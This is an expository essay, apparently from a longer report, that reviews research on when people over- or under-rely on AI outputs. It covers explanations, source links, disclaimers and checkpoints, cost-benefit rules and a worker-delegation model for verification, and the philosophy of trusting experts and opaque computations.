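The passages cut the time needed by more than a quarter, and people who used them caught about as many errors as people with the full article. But they also rejected more right entries, which is underreliance. On the measure described above, the passage and full-article groups both scored about 65 points, while the explanation group scored about 39. The passages let people tell right entries from wrong ones about as well as the full article did, but made them more likely to reject entries.

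Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an entry when the three paragraphs did not contain enough information to confirm it. This would matter most for entries that combine material from several places, such as a list of threats. In an exploratory analysis of these entries, people with the explanation were significantly less accurate than people with the full article. The passage group was also less accurate, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For short facts such as a location, the aid did not significantly affect accuracy.

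The explanation did poorly partly because of how the researchers produced and presented it. They prompted the model to justify each entry, although for some wrong entries the model explained why they were incorrect. Participants read that "a different AI will check the answer" and say whether it was correct, so they had some reason to treat a defence of the entry as an independent check. The result shows what happens when people rely on such a defence, and it may not apply to an AI system instructed to look for errors.

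Trust ratings may also reflect something other than an AI's accuracy. The groups rated their aids about equally trustworthy, but people with the explanation gave the highest rating to the AI that had filled in the table, even though its answers were equally accurate for everyone.

### Links to sources

Most people get AI answers in a chat window, where a short answer may come with reasons, links or both. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested these combinations on 308 adults in the United States in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person used a fictional AI called Theta to help answer eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

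Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. The researchers prepared the responses in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and confirmed that the links were real and relevant. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

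The middle columns of the table below show the share of people who ended up with Theta's answer. The last column estimates how many answers people would get right if Theta were right 90% of the time and people reacted to each kind of answer as they did in the experiment.

| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People's accuracy if Theta were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
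| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 63% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 72% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 69% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 74% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People accepted Theta's right answers more often than its wrong ones only when the answers included links, with or without an explanation.

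People overcame wrong answers more often with links alone (31.8% of the time) than with links and an explanation (23.1%). A designer who wants the highest total score might still include both, because an accurate system gives people few wrong answers to catch. With a 90%-accurate Theta, people who copied every answer would score 90%, far above any figure in the last column. The best choice of aid depends on how people respond, how often the system is wrong, and how serious its errors are.

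Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil question, for example, the wrong answer was "yes", but its explanation gave the country about 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is about half. People accepted these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, and three questions are too few to rule out other differences between these questions and the rest. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a careless slip in the explanation would also lead people to reject a right answer.

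Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on the task. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because the clickers were more careful to begin with.

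People click more when they know someone is observing them. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, and the click rate was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The rates people report in surveys can be higher still. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among those who reported problems such as unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. The respondents may well have been honest, because someone who verifies outputs now and then can truthfully answer yes without having checked a particular claim.

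For people who don't open them, links can only make an answer look better supported. Links raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 even when Theta was wrong. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, so people who followed them could find Theta's errors. Invented references would make an answer look similarly well supported but give readers no way to test it, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could make overreliance worse.

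### Warnings and prompts to think first

If people do not use the evidence in front of them, a designer can add a step meant to make them think harder, which psychologists call a cognitive forcing function. For example, a program might delay its advice or ask for the user's answer before showing its own. Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps on decisions about nutrition. Blanchard and colleagues include that study, and *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that these steps can reduce overreliance.

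Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, examined whether such measures also preserve the use of good advice. They recruited 400 people and gave each two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. The control group saw ordinary advice, and each of the other groups saw one of these changes:

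- A disclaimer reminded people to verify the advice and adapt it to their problem.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The advice gave the reasoning or the steps of the calculation but left out the final answer, so people had to work it out.

Bo and colleagues counted only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, because only then did the person have to choose between the two. The results for the logic questions follow.

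| Advice | Followed when right | Rejected when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both made people reject significantly more wrong advice. Both also seem to have made people follow less of the right advice, though those decreases were not statistically significant. Suppose the averages hold and 90 of 100 disputed pieces of advice are right. With highlighting, people would follow about 47 of the 90 right pieces instead of 59, and reject six of the ten wrong ones instead of four. They would lose about 12 right answers while avoiding about two errors.

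The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice. The improvement appeared on the logic questions but not on the jars, and it was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of this ratio (p = 0.04), so chance could explain it. The researchers had also asked participants not to consult other sources, so the disclaimer could at most have made them reread the question and the reasoning. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a message that appears on every answer.

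General warnings have been less effective in other tests. Blanchard and colleagues report that, in a study by Kıyak and colleagues, showing medical students the standard message that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. More specific information seems to work better. Cabrera and colleagues told people where a particular AI system tended to fail, which improved both their checking and their reliance in three domains. The manager would probably gain more from a note that a system often confuses percentages with percentage points than from a reminder that it can be wrong.

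None of the changes improved that ratio in the jar task. When Bo and colleagues counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, leaving out the final number raised the share of bad advice that people rejected from 15% to 43%, but cut the share of good advice they used from 91% to 67%. People also took much longer. Some may have rejected advice because they decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the effort, rather than because they noticed a mistake.

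Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had decided well. On the logic questions, it rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI's advice than after a right one. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, answered before seeing the AI's advice, which is itself a way to make people think. People who read the AI's answer before forming their own view might rely on it more.

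Organisations often build a pause into their procedures by requiring a person to approve each stage. Islam and colleagues built CoSLR, an AI system that drafts literature reviews and stops at three mandatory checkpoints for the user to approve the search strategy, select the papers and validate the final report. The developers asked 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, to try it for about 15 minutes and then rate how much they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

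Of the 63 participants, 22 rated their trust in unchecked summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 chose the middle and 19 gave a 1 or 2. These ratings reflect attitudes, and Islam and colleagues did not measure whether the summaries were wrong or whether the people who trusted them would have missed an error. Someone who gives a 4 may still read the summaries carefully when a thesis depends on the result. The ratings do suggest that pressing an approval button is weak evidence that a user checked the summary, since about a third of users might press it without checking. Some participants wanted more and clearer checkpoints, and others asked for better links between the text and its source papers, which would make each check easier.

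### Do explanations help only when they make checking easier?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that AI explanations often disappoint because they are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Describing the AI's reasoning or making the system easier to understand is not enough. Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation, which limits how much any explanation can help.

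For example, if an AI system claims that a maze can be exited on the left, anyone can confirm this by following a line drawn along the route. A description of how the system searches mazes would not show whether this exit can be reached. The manager's forecast of savings cannot be checked in the same way, because an explanation can list the forecast's assumptions but cannot confirm the result in advance.

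Much of the evidence fits the theory. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people missed most of the errors when they were given explanations, which contained article text to compare with the entry only if the model happened to include it. They caught most of the errors when they were given passages from the article. Among the explanations for wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, readers could refute only the contradictory ones on the spot, by comparing the answer with the details given to support it. Those explanations produced less overreliance than the consistent ones. Blanchard and colleagues similarly conclude from their wider review that aids that make verification easier have more reliable effects, and that explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

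Some results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Explanations raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when Theta was right, although few participants could have verified the answers from the explanation alone. If a system is usually right, anything that persuades people to accept its answers will improve their accuracy, whether or not they can check them. The theory therefore holds only if "useful" means helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than raising the number of right answers they give.

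Fok draws a related distinction between outcome-graded reliance, judged by whether the AI turned out to be right in that case, and strategy-graded reliance, judged by whether relying on it was a sensible strategy. A person who accepts a wrong answer from a system that is right 95% of the time does badly by outcome but may do well by strategy. All the experiments described here use outcome grading, so they can count a reasonable decision as an error.

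The disclaimer is another possible exception. It may have helped people on the logic questions without giving them any new evidence. If that result holds up, attention matters as well as the effort of checking, because the question and the reasoning were already on the screen and some people only had to read them again. This would not refute the theory, which concerns explanations rather than warnings, but a designer who followed the theory alone would overlook a simple measure.

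People may not check an output even when checking is easy. Opening a link took one click, but 189 people never did it. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people ignored explanations that were harder to understand than the task. The links were easier than that, but a page about the population of Brazil still takes longer to read than Theta's one-sentence answer. The passages were easier to check than the links because the relevant text appeared as soon as people asked for support, so they didn't have to search a web page.

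Users also cannot easily check whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants treated ChatGPT's reasons as a more or less faithful account of that process. Kim and colleagues point out that even developers find such faithfulness very hard to evaluate, and that other studies have often found it lacking. An answer can be wrong even when the reasons given for it sound sensible, and the reasons given for a right answer may have had little to do with how the model produced it. It is therefore safer for the manager to treat the explanation as further claims that she can check like any others.

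A practical way to tell the two kinds of aid apart is to ask whether the aid would look different if the answer were wrong. The paragraphs in the study by Irons and colleagues came from the article itself, so a wrong location would contradict them or be missing from them. A model told to justify an answer may write an equally fluent explanation whether the answer is right or wrong. A list of links looks the same either way until somebody opens one, and a confidence score means little until somebody has compared past scores with results.

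The manager can use this to check the claim that home visits cut admissions by a fifth. If she asks the AI system why the claim is true, it may give her a paragraph about early detection of illness that would sound just as plausible if the trial had found no effect. She should instead ask for the sentence that gives the number of admissions in each group, and look it up in the trial report. If 120 of 600 patients with home visits went into hospital, and 150 of 600 without them, she can work out in her head that the reduction is a fifth.

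## When is a check worth its cost?

Looking up the admission figures in one trial report takes the manager half an hour. If an hour of her time costs €60, the check costs €30. Whether the check is worth €30 depends on how likely the claim is to be wrong, how likely she is to notice the error, and how much a wrong claim would cost.

### The break-even rule

A check is worth its cost when

p × D × L > c

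Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, and D is the detection probability, the chance that the check finds an error if there is one. L is the loss she avoids by finding the error, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose one cited article in ten does not support the sentence that cites it, half an hour's reading would reveal this 80% of the time, and correcting the sentence would save the region €500. The check is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × €500 = €40 on average, so the manager should spend the €30 it costs. If a mistake in the staff newsletter would cost only €50, the same check is worth €4.

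L includes only losses she can still avoid. If she would fund the home visits regardless of the article's findings, or if the answer would arrive after her deadline, the check is worth nothing to her.

She will rarely know p, but she can calculate the break-even error rate for a check, c / (D × L). It is 7.5% for the €500 mistake and about 0.04% for a mistake that would cost €100,000. She doesn't need a precise estimate of p to believe that an AI summary is wrong more than 0.04% of the time.

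Checks can also cause losses, because people sometimes reject correct claims. If the manager wrongly rejects 5% of the correct claims and replacing each one costs €100, the average cost of a check rises by 0.9 × 0.05 × €100, or €4.50, to €34.50, and the check is still worth making.

A check can pass the break-even test and still be the wrong choice if a cheaper check gains more. Suppose that reading only the abstract costs €10 and finds half of the errors, which is worth €25, for a net gain of €15. Reading the whole article gains only €10, because the extra reading costs €20 and adds €15 of value. The manager should therefore stop at the abstract.

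*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this comparison for chains of AI agents in which each agent works from the previous one's output. A more thorough check is worthwhile if its extra cost is no more than the product of four quantities: the loss, the chance of an inherited error, the added probability of detecting it, and the chance that the agent makes no new error of its own. The last factor is needed because checking an agent's input cannot prevent new errors. Similarly, a perfect check of the trial report is of little use if the manager then copies the figures wrongly.

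Checking a text can cost far more than producing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated misinformation, estimates that the cheapest models generate an article for about 0.1 cents, while an AI agent needs over 20 cents to fact-check it. The break-even rule does not depend on this ratio, and 20 cents is very little if a false article could mislead patients. The ratio becomes a problem when the number of articles grows faster than the budget for checking them.

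### What passing a check proves

An output that has passed a check is more likely to be right than before, but how much more likely depends on three rates. Let π be the share of outputs that were right before the check, r the share of right outputs that the check accepts, and δ the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. (δ is 1 − D.) Then

share right among accepted outputs = πr / (πr + (1 − π)δ)

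Suppose the manager's check accepts 95% of right claims (r = 0.95) and 30% of wrong ones (δ = 0.3). If 900 of 1,000 claims are right, she accepts 855 right claims and 30 wrong ones, so about 97% of the accepted claims are right. If only 500 are right, she accepts 475 right claims and 150 wrong ones, and the share falls to 76%.

| Right before the check | Right among accepted claims | Right among rejected claims |
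|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 39% |
| 50% | 76% | 7% |
| 10% | 26% | 1% |

The last column shows that a failed check doesn't prove a claim wrong either. When 90% of the claims are right, nearly two in five of those she rejects are right, so she should look at them again before deleting them.

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) uses the rates r and δ to study AI systems that search for new knowledge by generating candidates, checking them and training on the ones that pass. As such a system uses up the easy discoveries, a smaller share of its candidates are both new and right. If δ stays the same, wrong candidates can eventually enter the training data faster than right ones.

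Their formula also gives the highest δ that keeps wrong outputs below a chosen share of those accepted. Suppose the limit is 5%, r is 0.95 and no right output is a repeat. The check can then accept up to 45% of wrong outputs if 90% of all outputs are right, 5% if half are right, and only about 0.6% if a tenth are right. A quick look may therefore be good enough for routine summaries, while a system that proposes untested treatments needs a far better check.

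People often check part of a document and then rely on all of it. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much evidence such a check provides. In one example, a document is equally likely to be entirely right or to contain two false claims. A reader checks five claims at random and finds them all right. If the document has ten claims, this check would miss two false ones 22% of the time, so passing it raises the chance that the document is entirely right from 50% to 82%. With 80 claims, the check would miss them 88% of the time, and passing it raises the chance only to 53%.

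Bańka and Chudziak got almost the same figures from artificial documents assembled from claims with known labels. They used the labels as a perfect checker, so the experiment confirms the calculation but does not test how well people check. The problem is also smaller when longer documents contain proportionally more errors. If a fifth of the claims in an unreliable document are false, passing five checks still raises the chance that an 80-claim document is reliable to 76%.

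On the same assumptions, if the manager looks up five of her 40 references and finds them all, the chance that the list is sound rises from 50% to about 57%. Whether this is enough depends on what she could gain and lose. Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting a document is worthwhile when the chance that it is reliable is at least L / (V + L), where V is the gain from accepting a reliable one and L is the loss from accepting an unreliable one. If L is four times V, she needs an 80% chance, which means checking 20 of the 40 references and takes an hour at three minutes each.

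### A model of delegating and checking

The person who checks an output often bears only a small part of the loss if an error gets through. An employee who approves a wrong forecast may suffer some embarrassment, while the region may lose millions. Under the break-even rule, a check can therefore be worthwhile for the region but not for the employee, even if they agree on every probability.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of this conflict. A worker chooses the probability d of delegating a task to an AI system and the effort s, from 0 to 1, spent checking its output. The detection function φ(s) gives the chance that this effort reveals an error. This chance is zero without effort, and each further unit of effort adds less to it. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand.

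Let w be the worker's own success rate and a the AI system's. The task can succeed because the worker did it, because the AI did it correctly, or because the worker found and corrected an AI error:

success = (1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w

If C is the cost of doing the task by hand, V(s) is the cost of checking and the AI itself costs nothing to run, the worker's expected cost is

cost = (1 − d)C + d[V(s) + (1 − a)φ(s)C]

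The worker's utility is the benefit from success, minus the loss from failure, minus this cost. The institution's utility has the same form, but the institution has more to gain and lose, and it counts only a fraction of the worker's cost. The worker chooses d and s to maximise their own utility, and the institution must accept the result.

Huang and colleagues prove that the worker's best choice is always manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation. Their default settings, in arbitrary units, show how the three compare:

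- The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%.
- Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution. Failure costs them 6 and 12.
- The institution counts 30% of the worker's cost.
- Manual work costs 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency, and checking costs s.
- The detection function is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's checking ability.

The results in the table are calculated from these settings, not measured. They describe a worker with β = 0.5, whose manual work costs 2.5.

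| Way of working | Task succeeds | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Unchecked delegation | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Checked delegation (α = 1) | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who cannot check the AI's output (α = 0) gains 1.1 by delegating, because for them the saved effort outweighs the lower success rate. The institution loses 1.85. The worker is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI's accuracy, so a reminder to be careful would not change their choice.

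A worker with α = 1 will check. Finding an error gives this worker a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, which is worth 0.75 × 14 = 10.5, or 8 after subtracting 2.5 for redoing the task. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so the worker chooses the effort s that maximises 0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s, where φ(s) is the share of errors found. The best effort is about 0.68, which finds 58% of the errors. This calculation applies the break-even rule to each small increase in effort.

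Finding an error is worth 18.75 to the institution, which counts only 30% of the effort, so it would prefer the worker to check with full effort. The gap is larger for weak checkers. At β = 0.5, a worker with α below about 0.18 doesn't check at all. A worker with α between about 0.18 and 0.37 checks, but finds so few errors that the institution would still be better off with manual work.

### Why behaviour changes abruptly

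For any given checking effort, the worker's utility changes linearly with d, the share of tasks delegated. The worker should therefore delegate every task if utility rises with d, and none if it falls. A small change in ability can reverse the slope and switch the worker between delegating everything and delegating nothing.

Under the default settings, a worker who cannot check switches between manual work and delegation at β = 0.72. At β = 0.73, manual work costs 1.35, less than the 1.4 the worker would lose through the AI's lower success rate, so the worker does everything by hand. At β = 0.71, manual work costs 1.45, so the worker delegates everything. The institution's utility falls from about 7.1 to 4.9, although the two workers are almost equally efficient.

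Under these settings, the change from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual because effort starts at zero and rises with ability. Huang and colleagues show that the sudden switch between manual work and delegation occurs because the model is linear in d. When they added a cost that rises with the square of d, some workers delegated only part of their tasks and the switch became smoother, but the conflict between worker and institution remained.

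Better checking ability can reduce the institution's utility over some range. At β = 0.8, a worker switches from manual work to checked delegation when α reaches about 0.35. The worker is indifferent between the two at that point, but the institution's utility drops from 7.2 to about 7.0 because the worker still misses about two-thirds of the AI's errors.

### How a better AI system can make results worse

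Suppose the AI system's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. At the old rate, a worker with β = 0.8 who cannot check the system's output did the task by hand, because manual work gave a utility of 3.5 and delegation only 3.1. Delegation now gives 3.8, so the worker switches. The task then succeeds 70% of the time instead of 75%, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

A worker with β = 0.5 was already delegating without checks, so the same improvement raises the institution's utility from 4.9 to 6.2. An institution that tested the new system only on people who already used the old one would observe this gain but not the loss.

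The harm occurs only when the AI's success rate is between about 68%, where the worker with β = 0.8 starts delegating, and about 74%, where the institution becomes better off than with manual work. A large enough improvement would move the AI past this range, so the result is not a general argument against better AI.

As AI improves and errors become rarer, there is also less reason to check, because a reviewer spends more effort for each error found. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, this makes reviewers more expensive to motivate, an effect Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human–AI contracting paradox. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a related finding by Athey and colleagues that workers may put less effort into gathering information when an AI system makes most of the decisions.

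*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to sustain a given level of checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. In a simple version of the model, a reviewer who earns R for each correct output chooses an effort of p × R, where p is the AI's error rate. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay 5 per correct output when p is 10%, and 50 when p is 1%.

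This matters only if the checks are still worth doing. Under the break-even rule, an institution should also want fewer checks when errors are rarer, unless each error is very harmful. A hospital may still need someone to look for one wrong dose in a thousand, but a newsletter editor can reasonably stop checking for errors that rare.

### Paying people to check

An employer who can see how much people check can pay for the checking itself. Huang and colleagues tested a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, paid by the institution to the worker. With this reward, more workers check, and AI reduces the institution's utility over a smaller range of abilities.

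The gain can be modest. For a worker with β = 0.5 and α = 0.3, the reward raises detection from about 23% to 31% of errors. Net of the reward, the institution's utility rises from about 6.25 to 6.56, still below the 6.75 from manual work. A worker with no checking ability ignores the reward because the effort outweighs it. If the reward were large enough to change that, the institution would be paying for effort that finds no errors. An employer has the same problem if it pays workers for clicking links or approval buttons.

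Yin and colleagues propose that employers pay reviewers a bonus for each error they correct, and replace the AI's answer with a wrong one in a small share of tasks so that reviewers always have something to find. In their simple model, planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying a bonus of 10 leads to a reviewer effort of 0.5, however rare the AI's own mistakes are. Because the employer already knows the right answers to the planted tasks, it can also measure how often reviewers catch the planted errors. This works only if reviewers cannot recognise planted errors and the errors resemble the ones the AI really makes.

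*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much overreliance to poor incentives, but it also reports that varying bonuses with the situation could make people rely less on an AI system that clearly outperformed them.

### One clinician and 38 chest X-rays

Huang and colleagues used records from an earlier radiology experiment to show how an institution might estimate the model's quantities. Clinicians had diagnosed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Huang and colleagues picked one clinician and 38 cases, and counted a case as a success only if the diagnosis matched expert labels on all 14 conditions.

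Working alone, the clinician succeeded in 17 cases (44.7%) and the AI system in 14 (36.8%). With the AI's predictions, the clinician succeeded in 15 (39.5%). Huang and colleagues estimated that the clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors, based on the single extra success over the AI alone. Under their model, this clinician should therefore work without the AI.

Adding or removing one case would completely change the estimate, which also depends on how the data were prepared. The clinician's recorded time was longer with the AI than without it. Huang and colleagues assumed that part of this time was spent entering results, and after they subtracted that part, the AI appeared to save about a third of the clinician's time. They also excluded cases in which the clinician seemed to have overridden a correct AI diagnosis, because in their model, people never reject a correct output. They describe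 the exercise as mapping data to parameters, not as empirically validating the model.

### When the truth never comes to light

In the model, the worker knows how often the AI is right. Huang and colleagues relax this assumption and find that overestimating the AI's accuracy leads to more harmful delegation. For example, the worker with β = 0.8 and no checking ability delegates if they believe the AI is right 70% of the time. If the true rate is 65%, the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 4.9.

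The model also assumes that a worker who finds an AI error is as likely to succeed on that task as on any other. This may be too optimistic, because the tasks the AI gets wrong may be hard for people too, and someone who has read a wrong answer may struggle to start afresh. If the worker with α = 1 and β = 0.5 checks as hard as before but corrects only 40% of the errors they detect, instead of 75%, the institution's utility falls from 8.5 to about 6.6, slightly less than from manual work.

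An institution can find such problems only if it eventually learns which outputs were right. Huang and colleagues could estimate the clinician's success rates because ten radiologists supplied reference diagnoses. The manager may have no such reference for her two-year savings forecast. If the region funds the visits everywhere and never estimates what would have happened without them, nobody can calculate how often such forecasts are wrong or how many errors her checks find.

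The lack of an outcome also changes the manager's incentives. The region can lose millions on home visits that don't work, but if nobody finds out, nobody will blame her. Her own loss in the break-even rule is then close to zero, so for her even a half-hour check isn't worth the time.

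## Can it be reasonable to rely on what one cannot check?

The manager has to decide whether to use the savings forecast even if nobody will ever learn whether it was right. People are in this position more often than they notice. She has probably never examined the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, or checked that her car needed the repair the garage recommended, but it would be foolish to wait to believe either claim until she had.

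### Depending on experts

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can be rational to believe what one cannot check. A layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim because she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. She may be unable to do the research, judge it or even understand it. Her reasons concern the expert, for example that he has studied the question for years and that his colleagues respect his work. Hardwig thinks that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

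Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics article whose 99 authors measured how often a certain kind of particle appears. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. One of the groups that analysed the data then spent about 60 person-years on a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article.

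A layperson may still refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

He also requires the chain of reliance to end with someone who has the evidence. If the manager relies on a colleague, and the colleague relies on a statistician who has read the trials, the chain ends with the statistician. If the colleague took the claim from an AI summary, the chain may not end with anyone who has read the trials and can judge whether they support the claim.

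Hardwig adds that the layperson's reasons are evidence for the expert's competence, but not for the claim itself. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects this part of the theory and keeps the rest. The disagreement matters little for the manager, because on both views she needs good grounds for relying on the source.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig's layperson has the most trouble when two experts disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how she could reasonably choose between them without becoming an expert herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials and ratings by other experts, their interests, and their track records. An AI system can supply some of these better than others.

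Goldman distinguishes following an argument from judging the person who makes it. Someone who cannot follow a debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, which is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise, because a well-coached witness can give them too. This sort of evidence is weaker still with an AI system, which can supply any number of arguments and can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one.

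A user can easily find agreement by asking a second AI system, but that agreement may be weak evidence that the first answer is true. Goldman shows that an opinion copied from another source adds no evidence beyond that source, and two AI systems may have learned from the same texts.

An AI system's credentials are harder to interpret than a person's. Goldman treats a degree as a sign that established experts have found someone competent. A doctor who passes a medical examination has usually also spent years with patients, so people reasonably infer abilities that the examination did not test. They can't make the same inference about an AI system that gets the same mark.

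Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI system has no fee to protect, but its developer wants satisfied customers, and the person who wrote its instructions may want a particular answer. If the home-care company used an AI system to produce the savings forecast, the manager should consider the company's interest in the contract just as she would if an employee had written the forecast.

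Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. He argues that laypeople can use it even if they couldn't judge the expert's earlier answers when they were given, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may become obvious to everyone later. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. Few people can assess it now, but anyone there on that day can look up and see whether it was right. Similarly, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell that the car runs again.

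The manager can establish an AI system's track record by asking it 500 old questions in an afternoon, whereas a juror, as Goldman points out, cannot investigate the past performance of two rival witnesses. But as with calibration, the manager would have to repeat the test after each update.

### Processes that no person can follow

Some philosophers have asked whether a machine's good track record is enough reason to rely on it when nobody can follow how it reaches its results. Paul Humphreys, who writes about computer simulations, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter for whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if a person could not know them all, given human limits. For example, if an AI model performs ten billion multiplications to choose one token, a person checking one per second would need more than 300 years to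 check them all.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two obstacles to checking a computation. A person may have no access to the steps, or may have access but lack the time to work through them. A complete printout of the ten billion multiplications would remove only the first obstacle. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* quotes a 2004 passage in which Humphreys concluded that computational science must give up its insistence on transparency but left open what should replace it.

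Durán and Formanek's answer is computational reliabilism. It adapts Goldman's older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. A reliable machine and an unreliable one can both make a good cup today, but the reliable one is more likely to make a good cup next time. Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher is similarly justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation, even if nobody can follow every step.

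In Goldman's original theory the process only has to be reliable, and the believer need not know that it is. Durán and Formanek also want reasons for thinking so, and they name four sources:

- Verification and validation. In their usage, verification tests whether the program correctly solves the mathematical model, and validation compares the results with the world.
- Robustness analysis, which examines whether differently built models give the same result. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy in this way.
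- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

They admit that each source needs support in turn. For instance, a simulation that relies on random numbers is only as good as the program that generates them. They do not say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

Durán has extended the theory from simulations to algorithms more broadly, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to AI in medicine. The theory applies only partly to the manager's summary. A climate simulation solves equations that scientists wrote, so programmers can test whether it solves them correctly, but no equations define a correct summary of research on home visits. The case for relying on a language model therefore has to rest mostly on comparing its past outputs with the facts.

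### Whose reliability?

A system's reliability can depend on who uses it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, give the example of a rescue robot whose screen displays "door, 100%". A newcomer may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Schmidt and Blatt therefore assess the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including how that person interprets the result. They also argue for independent certifiers, since most users can't make this assessment themselves. The certifiers would need to know the system's main design choices and the problems its developers expect.

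Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, also treat the person and the system as a single process. They ask what complementarity adds to the case for relying on that process. Complementarity means that the two together do better than either alone. Suppose a doctor misreads 20 of 100 scans, an AI system misreads 15, and the doctor using the system misreads 12. The pair achieves complementarity, and a patient has some reason to accept its next reading.

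Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity one indicator of reliability among several. It is not necessary for reliability, because nobody can improve on an AI system that makes no mistakes. It is not sufficient either, because a doctor who misread 60 scans and a system that misread 55 would achieve complementarity if they misread 50 together, but no patient should rely on them. The other indicators include whether the task is well defined, whether somebody has tested the process under the conditions in which people use it, and whether anyone monitors it after an update.

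Ferrario and colleagues give the example of Jack, a mathematics student who solves exercises with a free chatbot. He asks for intermediate steps, tries unusual cases and compares the results with his textbook. His classmate Lloyd, who has forgotten his homework, has some reason to accept Jack's answers because Jack has a record of catching the chatbot's mistakes. They still rate the process as low in reliability because no one has seriously tested this chatbot on mathematics.

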